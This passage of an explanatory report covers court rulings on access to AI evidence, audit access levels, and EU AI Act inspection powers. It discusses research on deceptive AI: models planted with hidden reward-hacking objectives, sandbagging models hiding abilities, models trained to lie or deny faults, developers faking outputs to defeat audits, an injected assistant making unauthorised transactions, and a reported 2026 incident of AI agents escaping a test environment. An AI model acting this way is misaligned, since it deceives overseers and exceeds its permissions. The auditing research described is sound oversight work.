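UnitedHealth wanted to begin with only the question of whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. The court refused because the plaintiffs were suing on behalf of a larger group and the issues were too closely connected to separate. On 9 March 2026 the magistrate judge ruled on seven categories of request, six of which are in the table.

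| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Claims policies | Policies and staff training for skilled nursing facilities since 2017; documents analysing nH Predict | Documents on facilities that do not use nH Predict, and on compliance with general medical standards |
| Development | Documents on how nH Predict works, its design, goals and use; the developers' names | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
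| Finances | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on the savings it expected | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Documents on government investigations into AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations related to other algorithms or AI tools |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and disciplinary records of staff who make post-acute care recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
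| Oversight | Documents from the AI Review Board about nH Predict; the members' names | Nothing in this category |

The remaining category was the names of employees involved in issuing denial notices or training the staff who did. UnitedHealth had named the medical directors who reviewed the named plaintiffs' claims and nine people involved in training, which the judge found insufficient for a group claim. But UnitedHealth had said that thousands of employees were involved in the notices, so the judge set specific terms for providing names and contact details instead of simply granting the request. This is one of the clearest examples in the order of the judge taking burden into account.

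Patients had almost no other way to learn most of this. A patient who receives a denial cannot tell whether a physician decided independently or accepted the program's prediction. A Senate investigation had reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That increase is suggestive, but it does not show who made each decision. Instructions to staff from before and after the change could help, as could records of whether UnitedHealth rewarded employees for following the program.

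The source code might reveal how nH Predict calculated its predictions, but the contract claims depend on how people used them. The judge denied the request for the code because it was irrelevant to those claims, without discussing whether producing it would be disproportionate. The code and data could be central in a lawsuit alleging that the predictions were inaccurate or discriminatory.

UnitedHealth also argued that the requests rested on a "faulty premise", since it denied using nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The judge said this was a question for later in the case and did not justify withholding the evidence. UnitedHealth then relied on a sworn statement that naviHealth did not use the program in rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. The plaintiffs had no evidence to contradict it, so they did not get the documents about those facilities. This seems reasonable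 if the statement is accurate, but if it were inaccurate, outsiders would find it hard to get the evidence to show that.

### Requests for source code and training data

In *X Corp. v. Apple Inc* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas denied a direct request for OpenAI's code. X Corp. and its co-plaintiff X.AI, which offer the rival chatbot Grok, allege that Apple and OpenAI unlawfully shut Grok out of the iPhone by making ChatGPT the only chatbot built into its operating system. They wanted the code to show that Apple could have integrated Grok or several chatbots at once, and to answer any defence that this was technically infeasible.

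OpenAI had already supplied technical descriptions of the relevant application programming interfaces, through which other software uses its models. It also offered the plaintiffs a choice of two agreements, one barring both sides from using secret source code as evidence and the other ruling out arguments that the code made integration infeasible. The plaintiffs accepted neither.

Magistrate Judge Hal Ray refused the request for OpenAI's code on 22 January 2026. He concluded that the code was irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok, and that producing it would be disproportionate even if it were relevant. He required any party requesting such sensitive material to show that it had first tried to get the necessary information without it, and the plaintiffs had not. Ray did not order OpenAI to produce less sensitive material instead, but he noted that the plaintiffs still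 had ample opportunity to gather evidence about feasibility.

This reasoning resembles the AI Act's last-resort rule for source code. It also departs from the usual practice, which Ray had described a page earlier, of placing the burden on the party that opposes a request. But he had already found the code irrelevant, so this was only an alternative reason.

In *Lokken*, the judge relied on relevance when refusing the code and ordering design documents. *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, is a clearer example of a judge using proportionality to choose less burdensome material. In that case, authors claim that Meta copied their books to train its Llama language models. Developers usually train such a model first on a very large body of text (pre-training), then refine it with smaller datasets (post-training). Meta had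 already handed over its pre-training datasets, but the authors also wanted the post-training data it used to stop Llama from reproducing copyrighted text.

The plaintiffs first asked Meta for what Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson called "a staggering amount of data", then narrowed the request at his direction. On 8 January 2025 he ordered Meta to produce the datasets it had used to train Llama to avoid intellectual property violations. He also gave Meta seven days to state formally whether it had used another dataset, which a witness had mentioned, for the same purpose, and ordered Meta to produce it if so. He declined to order production of datasets on unrelated safety subjects, such as hate and elections, and of another category he found too vague.

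The parties disagreed about whether the datasets contained text from the books, and the witness's testimony was ambiguous. Hixson recognised that the authors could not prove what was in datasets they did not have. They only had to show that Meta had used collections containing copyrighted works to create the data, so passages might have ended up in it. Meta argued that any such passages would only duplicate material it had already produced. Hixson thought this was probably correct but ordered production anyway, because each additional copy might be a separate infringement.

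He declined to require the raw data from which Meta had made these datasets, concluding that this would be disproportionate because the data was massive and "of dubious value". He relied on Meta's own published papers. In one, Meta described setting aside millions of examples from outside suppliers and getting better results from a much smaller collection, which it stopped expanding at 27,540 examples. That is good evidence that the raw data would be burdensome to produce, but weaker evidence that it would have little value in court. Text that is poor material for training a chatbot might still show which books Meta copied, though examples that Meta never used for training would matter less to a claim about training.

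### Where the judges agree and disagree

In all these disputes, access depended more on the exact claims and defences than on the importance of AI or the size of the company. The Minnesota and Texas orders quote all six factors but do not work through them one by one. Neither analyses the parties' relative access to information, even though the companies held almost everything at issue. Hixson came closer to doing so when he refused to make the authors prove the contents of data that only Meta could see.

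A company's choice of defence can also affect how much it has to reveal. In New York, OpenAI's fair use defence helped make millions of otherwise unrelated conversations relevant. In Texas, OpenAI offered to drop the feasibility argument about its code. This offer weakened the plaintiffs' explanation of why they needed the code, though Ray did not say that it decided the matter.

The judges disagree most clearly about whether an examiner must try less burdensome methods first. Ray would require it for source code, while Stein found no duty to choose the least burdensome way of producing chat logs. The difference is understandable in part, because the logs were relevant while the code was not, and X would have been reading a competitor's most sensitive files. Even so, OpenAI's code received stronger protection than the private conversations of people outside the lawsuit.

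The courts also differ in how much they rely on the examined company's own account. Hixson let Meta declare whether it had used one dataset for the relevant purpose, and the Minnesota judge accepted UnitedHealth's sworn statement about where it used nH Predict. Wang did not let OpenAI decide, through its own searches, which conversations the newspapers would see. A declaration about a single fact is easier to challenge later because one document or witness can contradict it, whereas a flawed search of 20 million conversations might leave no sign of what it had missed.

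## Levels of access and what each lets an examiner find out

When judges refused to order disclosure of the source code behind nH Predict or the raw data behind Llama, they were predicting how much the material would help resolve the case, which is the fifth proportionality factor. A judge usually has only the parties' arguments on which to base this prediction. Researchers can test such predictions by building AI systems with a known fault, giving examiners different kinds of access and recording who finds it. The results support deeper access for some questions but give little reason for it on others.

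### One label, several kinds of access

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box are too vague to define an examiner's rights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the kinds of access that outsiders can have when they test the most advanced models before release. In its black-box category, an examiner may use more than the public product. They may also query versions saved at different points in training, switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs, and use a version that never learned to refuse harmful requests. The version without refusals matters because, when the public model refuses a request, the examiner can't tell from the refusal whether the model is unable to help or only declining to.

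Their grey-box category adds log-probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each word of its reply, and a limited view of activations, the numbers the model's layers compute while processing an input. The examiner can also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) to see what abilities emerge. White-box access gives the examiner all the activations and gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change in the input, or in a number inside the model, would change the output.

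In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) use "grey-box" differently, to mean access to logs, the operator's instructions to the model, and records of the tools it used, but not to the model's internals. A company could therefore keep a promise of grey-box access by providing either output probabilities or logs, but not both. Brundage and colleagues place logits, the raw scores behind those probabilities, in their lowest audit level with black-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box. A contract or court order would do better to list the materials the examiner will receive.

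Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the data used to fine-tune the model, planted a false entry in the documents the assistant consults, or hidden instructions in a message it read. The firm can trace the assistant's actions through its logs and replay them on the parts it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's developer can check whether poisoned training examples caused the behaviour. A regulator that has only the outputs must build an imitation of the system and experiment on that, so its conclusions are much less certain. If the developer has updated the model since the incident, the regulator may be unable to reproduce what happened.

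The example also shows why types of access can't be ranked on a single scale from shallow to deep. If the false entry was in the firm's own document store, an examiner could find the cause in the firm's records but not in the model's weights.

Examiners can use interviews and internal records to answer other questions that no inspection of a model can settle. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to find out who wrote a safety document, who was responsible for what, and what incentives those people had, because this helps them judge how far to trust the rest of the evidence. The staff training and pay records in *Lokken* are evidence of this kind.

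Working on a company's premises does not guarantee access to its model. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. It covered only seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

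### The 2024 argument against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, takes one side of the debate over how much access examiners need. An examiner with black-box access, who can only send inputs and read the outputs, will try a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends on how skilfully the examiner chooses them. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

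A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five words, which is too many to test, and a backdoor might respond to only one of them. An examiner who can see activations or fine-tune the model can look for the misbehaviour without guessing the trigger. The examiner can use some of these techniques through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

In the same year, Rohan Alur and Sarah Cen, who later co-wrote the Goyal study, argued that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs. The two positions are compatible, because a particular audit may need more than the minimum.

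According to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), outside auditors generally still had only black-box access to models before release. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights private.

### Two proposed scales

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. Level 1 combines black-box access with basic information about training data, safeguards and the company's own tests. Level 2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and a detailed description of how the company tested the model. Level 3 gives access to the model's internals and the full internal test reports. Examiners get at least 20 working days at the first two levels and longer at the third.

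They suggest level 1 for a minor update or a model that poses little risk, level 2 for a significant jump in capability, and level 3 for a step change or when the decision to release a model depends on the results. But whoever chooses the level must already have some idea how capable the model is, which is what the examination is supposed to establish. That idea will often come from the company.

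The time limit may matter as much as the level of access. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues point out that examiners with so little time can hardly use extra documents, and that deeper access takes longer to make use of.

Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels by how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels cover the company as well as its models, and each relies less on the company's word than the one before.

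| Level | Length | Main access | What it can detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system; some internal information; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment |
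| 2, moderate | Months or more | Grey-box access; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
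| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for the most advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible and guessed that either could cost several million dollars a year.

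The scale is designed to prevent "abstraction errors," in which an auditor is right about the part of a company it examined but wrong about the whole. An auditor might test a well-behaved public model and never see a riskier internal one, or test a configuration that the company changes a week later. Workday's customers each choose their own settings, so even a flawless audit of one employer's configuration would teach an auditor little about another's.

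Both scales' claims about what each level can detect are plausible, but they are expert judgements rather than measurements. Charnock and colleagues write that different forms of access "do not appear to be substitutable", but on the same page they suggest that deeper access or fuller information could partly make up for a shortage of time, which an experiment could test.

### Trading access for data and computing power

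Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor who cannot get deeper access could compensate with more data or computing power. In their experiments, a small neural network called a probe stands in for the auditor. It receives whatever an auditor would see and estimates what the auditor wants to know.

They varied access, data and computing power together. Access ranged from the model's final answer alone to its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation. They measured data by the number of queries and computing power by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the probe. For each combination, they trained the probe 64 times with different random choices, then tested it on cases not used in training.

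Joining the combinations of access and data that perform equally well produces curves like the contour lines on a map. If a curve runs from a point with deep access and little data to one with shallow access and plenty of data, the auditor can substitute one for the other. If the curves run parallel to the data axis, extra data doesn't improve performance. The results set only a lower limit on what an auditor could do with given resources, since someone might design a better probe.

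**Unequal treatment.** In the first experiment the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2 |

If a hiring tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the gap in selection rates is 0.10. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers on artificial data and deliberately made some fairer than others. The probe used between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group.

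For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, using more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. For a hiring tool with a gap of 0.10, the largest of these improvements is as big as the gap.

The fairness gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them to measure it. If the auditor compares the selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ of *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]. At rates of 0.5 and 0.4, this is about 0.10 with 50 people in each group, which is too large to distinguish the gap from chance, and about 0.01 with 5,000. An auditor who has the weights can generate as many outputs as computing power allows, but still needs realistic applicant data to feed in.

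**False answers.** A company can defeat an output-based audit by misreporting the outputs. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a precedent for manipulated tests. In the second experiment, which used 1,500 small classifiers, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different one. The substitute is the most similar case that gets the opposite answer with about the same confidence. The auditor of a hiring tool might record an acceptance for an applicant the tool rejects.

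Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of false answers a detector catches against the share of honest answers it wrongly flags, at every possible alarm threshold. The area equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, counting ties as half. For example, if three false answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the false answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

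A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, because AUROC does not account for how common the fault is. If one answer in 100 is false, a detector that flags 90% of the false answers and 10% of the honest ones will raise 11 false alarms for every correct one.

When the probe saw only the classifier's yes-or-no answers, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, access to the raw score behind each answer added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains bring the average AUROC to only about 0.69, but that average includes very small probes and very few queries. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model, particularly with deeper access.

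The experiment favours the auditor by assuming that the dishonest developer swaps the query but truthfully reports the internal numbers the swapped query produces. A more determined company could try to fake those too. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a single answer but did not test it.

**Lies.** The third experiment used four published language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and wrongly judged a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

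| AUROC, averaged over the four models | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Seeing one hidden layer helped the auditor slightly more than having thirty times as much data, and the best results needed both. The auditor did not need to see the whole model, because the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the score on average and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, using a probe 25 times larger improved the score by at most 0.035.

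The averages hide large differences between the models. Using only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model, so full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral's model. On Mistral's model, more data could replace the missing layers, and deeper layers kept helping. A regulator that based its access requirement on tests of Gemma would have set it too low for Mistral's model.

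The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, where a harmful request pressured the model into changing its usual answer, detection fell to roughly chance on two of the language models. When the probe had access to hidden layers, more training data made results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse on average, and in some cases deeper access also made them worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect traces of the instruction to lie, which would be absent when a model lies for another reason.

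This is a serious limitation for an examiner who doesn't know what form a problem will take. The experiments also assume a supply of cases with known answers. The probes for the first two tasks learned from more than 1,000 similar classifiers whose faults the researchers already knew, and the lie detector learned from labelled lies. An examiner facing one proprietary hiring system would have neither. The classifiers had only five input features, the language models all had publicly downloadable weights, and every result relied on the same general probe design. The findings are good evidence that the value of access varies with the task, but the exact exchange rates may not hold for a commercial system.

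### Looking for a fault that nobody has described

Goyal and colleagues used probes to look for something they had already identified. In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden fault in a model and other teams try to discover what it is. In the best-known game, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it during training, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model did not.

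This result favours deeper access, but it depends on a single unsuccessful team. The successful team that Goyal and colleagues describe also had the training data, so the comparison cannot separate the value of seeing inside the model from the value of reading that data.

Examiners can have a model's weights and still misjudge it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or concealing their abilities during tests. Two of them were. The team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and analyse activations, but it classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three models that were not sandbagging, and the only model it recommended for deployment was a sandbagger. The activation analysis would have led to somewhat better answers, but it also produced false alarms,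 and the team did not trust it enough to rely on it.

The team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on one correct example of a test task consistently brought out the hidden abilities. But it sometimes also improved models that were hiding nothing, which made them look as if they had been, and the team ran out of time before it could try the method everywhere. It got two of the five models right. One team and a handful of models are too few to establish a success rate, but the game shows that time and a trustworthy method can be scarcer than access.

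Games with human teams are hard to repeat, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the humans with an AI investigator. They trained each of 56 models to show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and to deny it. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary conversation, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts.

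The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none used the model's internals. They made the model finish a reply the investigator had begun, continue raw text, or write the user's side of a conversation, while a second AI system supplied many varied prompts. Researchers class these as black-box tools, but an ordinary chat window does not offer them. An examiner could therefore gain a good deal from a more flexible interface without seeing the weights.

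White-box tools helped on the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained most thoroughly to deny their faults, they lowered the rate by almost four percentage points. Some tools led the investigator to pursue false leads. One, intended to make the models more honest, often made them admit to faults they did not have. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of such tools.

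Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, put the idea behind the fifth factor into mathematics, though they were not writing about law. Let *D* be the questions an examiner has asked and the model's answers, *V* the model's own explanation, and *W* some additional evidence from inside the model. The examiner wants to predict the model's decision *Y* in a new case *X*. If Acc\* is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the given evidence, then

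0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

The term *I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the examiner would learn about the decision from *W* beyond what they already know. If *W* adds nothing new, the gain is zero, however secret or expensive the material is. A judge who asks whether the source code would add anything to the design documents is asking about the same quantity, but can't calculate it.

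Zhong and colleagues then trained 720 small models to follow hidden rules. Each rule used one to four of the ten facts in a case to make a decision, such as whether to buy a car. The examiner, again an AI system, saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the model explained its decisions truthfully, black-box questioning did at least as well as any white-box method. When the model gave no explanation or a misleading one, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Several other white-box methods gave no reliable benefit.

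The test models themselves may be partly responsible for these weak results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training a model to follow one narrow rule can damage its other abilities. They examined 80 of the models from *Pando*, which scored 85.7% as high as the base model on a conversation test and 46.7% as high on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Retraining these models by another method recovered much of the loss. One white-box method, which reads a model's provisional answers from its middle layers, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had improved most. *Pando* may therefore underestimate how well the method could work on a commercial model without this damage.

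The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the benefits measured on planted faults carry over to natural ones. The games are stronger evidence that deep access does not guarantee a correct answer than of how often it would help.

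### Fitting the access to the question

The best-supported conclusion is that an examiner should define the question before asking for a level of access. For Mobley's age claim, the most useful material would probably be a large set of decisions, along with the applicants' ages and each employer's settings. If no record of the ages exists, the examiner could submit invented applications that differ only in signs of age.

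But giving examiners more data can be more intrusive than giving them access to the model's internals. OpenAI had to hand over 20 million conversations by people outside the lawsuit, whereas sharing a few layers of activations from test questions need not expose any customer. A company worried about its trade secrets may prefer to supply records, while its customers might prefer it to give access to the model. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over combinations of data and model access. The people in the records would not take part in that bargaining.

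Regulators could commission such experiments on published models and use the results as a rough guide. They could not run the full method on a disputed commercial system, because it requires every level of access and knowing the correct answers in advance. The contrast between Gemma and Mistral is a reason to allow a margin above the minimum these experiments suggest.

Some rules, such as the AI Act's rule for source code, allow deeper access only when lighter means have failed. The experiment with false answers shows a problem with this condition. False outputs can look normal, so an examiner who sees only the outputs would do no better than chance at spotting them, and would have no evidence that the lighter means had failed.

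One remedy would be a small check near the start of an examination. At Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level, auditors would verify that the model they are testing is the one customers use. An examiner could also inspect the internal calculations behind a few dozen randomly chosen answers, much as Judge Scheindlin ordered five backup tapes before deciding about the rest. A mismatch would give the examiner a reason to look further, though a clean result on so small a sample would not prove that the company was honest.

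## How the EU AI Act's risk classes set the depth of checks

Under the EU AI Act, an examiner's right to evidence about an AI system depends largely on the system's risk class. Legislators sorted AI systems in advance, mainly by purpose, and attached duties and inspection powers to each class. In July 2026 they amended this scheme through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

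### Sorting systems into classes

The European Commission lists four risk classes: unacceptable, high, transparency, and minimal or no risk. The Act bans the practices in the unacceptable class, such as using AI to infer employees' emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break these newer bans without intending such content if its system foreseeably and repeatably produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. An examiner may therefore have to test the system to find out whether it is legal.

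According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 6*, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. It is high-risk on product grounds if it is a product covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Medical devices are in Section A of the annex, where the AI Act's requirements apply directly. Civil aviation and, since the Omnibus, machinery are in Section B, where sector rules have to incorporate those requirements instead.

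Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, border control, and justice and democracy. A system has to match one of the listed uses, not just operate in one of the areas. For example, the list includes tools that filter or score job applicants. It also includes identifying people remotely by their faces, but not checking that someone is who they claim to be.

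Under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts with the intended purpose "as specified by the provider". According to Mondaq's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, neither actual use nor human involvement affects the class. A tool designed to score job applicants is therefore high-risk before anyone uses it, and remains so even if a recruiter reviews every score.

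Some Annex III systems are exempt from the high-risk class because they pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, a system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect departures from earlier decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment. Software that converts résumés to a common format might qualify. But an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, so most tools that score applicants would not qualify.

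The provider decides whether it qualifies for this exemption. It must write down its reasoning before release, show it to an authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish the registration duty, but Cooley, a law firm, reports that Parliament and the Council refused and only simplified the procedure. Without registration, an authority might not know that a company has claimed the exemption, and so wouldn't know to ask for its reasoning.

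Transparency duties apply mainly to chatbots and AI-generated content. A chatbot's provider must ensure users know they are not talking to a person, and deepfakes need labels. These duties can apply on top of the high-risk requirements. All other AI systems are free of obligations, and an estimate from when the Commission was preparing the Act put their share at 85%. Rules for general-purpose models are separate and depend partly on training compute.

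### A high-risk label without an outside examiner

A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products before they go on sale. The provider chooses the body, much as it would a hired auditor, but the body's rights of access come from legislation instead of a contract. Market surveillance authorities mainly check systems that are already on the market.

| Class | Who checks before release | What an outside examiner can get | When duties apply |
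|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Nobody, since release is illegal | Evidence from an authority's investigation | 2 February 2025; newer bans from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk products (Annex I, Section A) | A notified body or the manufacturer, depending on the product law | Documentation and data; the trained model as a last resort | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk biometric uses | The provider if it has applied official standards in full; otherwise a notified body | The same, if a notified body is involved | 2 December 2027 |
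| Other high-risk uses (Annex III) | The provider | After release, documentation and data; source code as a last resort | 2 December 2027 |
| Exempt Annex III systems | The provider | A registration entry; the provider's reasoning on request | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems with transparency duties only | Nobody | Notices and labels that users can see | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking content from older generators |
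| All other systems | Nobody | No routine access | No duties |

In seven of the eight Annex III areas, providers assess their own systems. The European Commission's *Article 43* calls this procedure internal control, "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies, and checks its design and development process. The maker of a hiring tool could do all of this without showing the tool to anyone outside the company.

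Providers of high-risk systems must, however, manage risks, govern their data, keep logs and store their documentation for ten years. A later investigator should therefore find records that an unregulated company might never have made.

Whether a biometric system needs an outside assessor depends on technical standards, not on how dangerous the system is. A provider that has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards, which translate the legal requirements into technical ones, may choose internal control, meaning it assesses the system itself. If neither the standards nor equivalent specifications exist, it must use an outside assessor, called a notified body. Because the standards are late, early biometric systems could face more outside scrutiny than later ones that are just as risky. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts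 as the notified body.

Manufacturers can sometimes avoid a notified body too, even though their products are high-risk only because the law requires outside assessment. Some product laws let them apply harmonised standards instead, and the Omnibus confirmed that adding high-risk AI does not remove this choice. Those standards must also cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Where a notified body does assess the product, the old text let it see the data, run tests and, as a last resort, inspect the trained model. The Omnibus added the rules on quality management, access to premises and periodic audits.

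### Data first, the trained model last

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure that notified bodies follow, and the Omnibus left it unchanged. The notified body examines the technical documentation that the provider submits. Where relevant and necessary, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. It can demand further evidence or tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.

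The notified body can then ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. It must give reasons, show that it needs the model to assess compliance, and have tried all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. Its access remains subject to EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets. A system that passes receives a certificate. If the training data breach the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

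Market surveillance authorities begin with the same kinds of material under Article 74, which the Omnibus also left unchanged. Their last resort is the source code, which Annex VII does not mention. Article 74, conversely, does not mention the trained model's weights. The difference could matter because the code used to train a hiring model may reveal little about which applicants it favours, whereas the weights contain what it learned. To get the weights, an authority would have to rely on its general powers over products, which Article 74 preserves.

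The conditions also differ by one word. A notified body must have exhausted other means *and* found them insufficient, but an authority needs only to have done one *or* the other. Read literally, this lets an authority ask for the code as soon as the lighter checks have failed, without trying every alternative.

Under both rules, an examiner can see applicants' records before seeing the model, although the records may be more sensitive. Under Article 74, the first checks also depend on the provider's data and documentation, which may be false. A notified body is somewhat better placed because it can run its own tests before requesting the model.

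Article 77 covers a different group of examiners, the public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies investigating discrimination. *Article 77* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and new wording side by side. Before the Omnibus, these bodies could request documentation about Annex III systems and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now they must ask that authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer if necessary. The new text covers information as well as documentation and is no longer limited to Annex III, but access must still be necessary for the body's work.

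This adds an intermediary, and the authority must respond "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. The European Parliament and Council noted that rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly, so the delay from the extra step will vary by country.

If the documents don't establish whether someone's rights have been infringed, the rights body can make a reasoned request for technical testing of a high-risk system. The market surveillance authority must then organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the rights body closely. For a claim like Mobley's, a test with invented applications could be more useful than the documents.

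A national authority may also find that the missing evidence belongs to another company, because the provider built its product on that company's general-purpose model. If the authority has made all appropriate efforts to get information about the model and still cannot finish its investigation, it can ask the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises such models. Under the provision reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the AI Office, rather than the authority investigating the product, decides which information is relevant and has 30 days to supply it.

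### Later deadlines, smaller firms and a stronger AI Office

The European Parliament and Council postponed most of the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The duties will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Until then, the power to request source code has little practical effect, because it is meant for checking requirements that do not yet apply.

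Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt from the high-risk requirements unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so one lawful early sale can exempt later copies of the same design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. But a private employer could keep using an old hiring tool indefinitely if its design didn't change significantly, while a competitor's nearly identical new one had to meet every requirement. Frequent software updates may make this less common, but not every update is a significant change.

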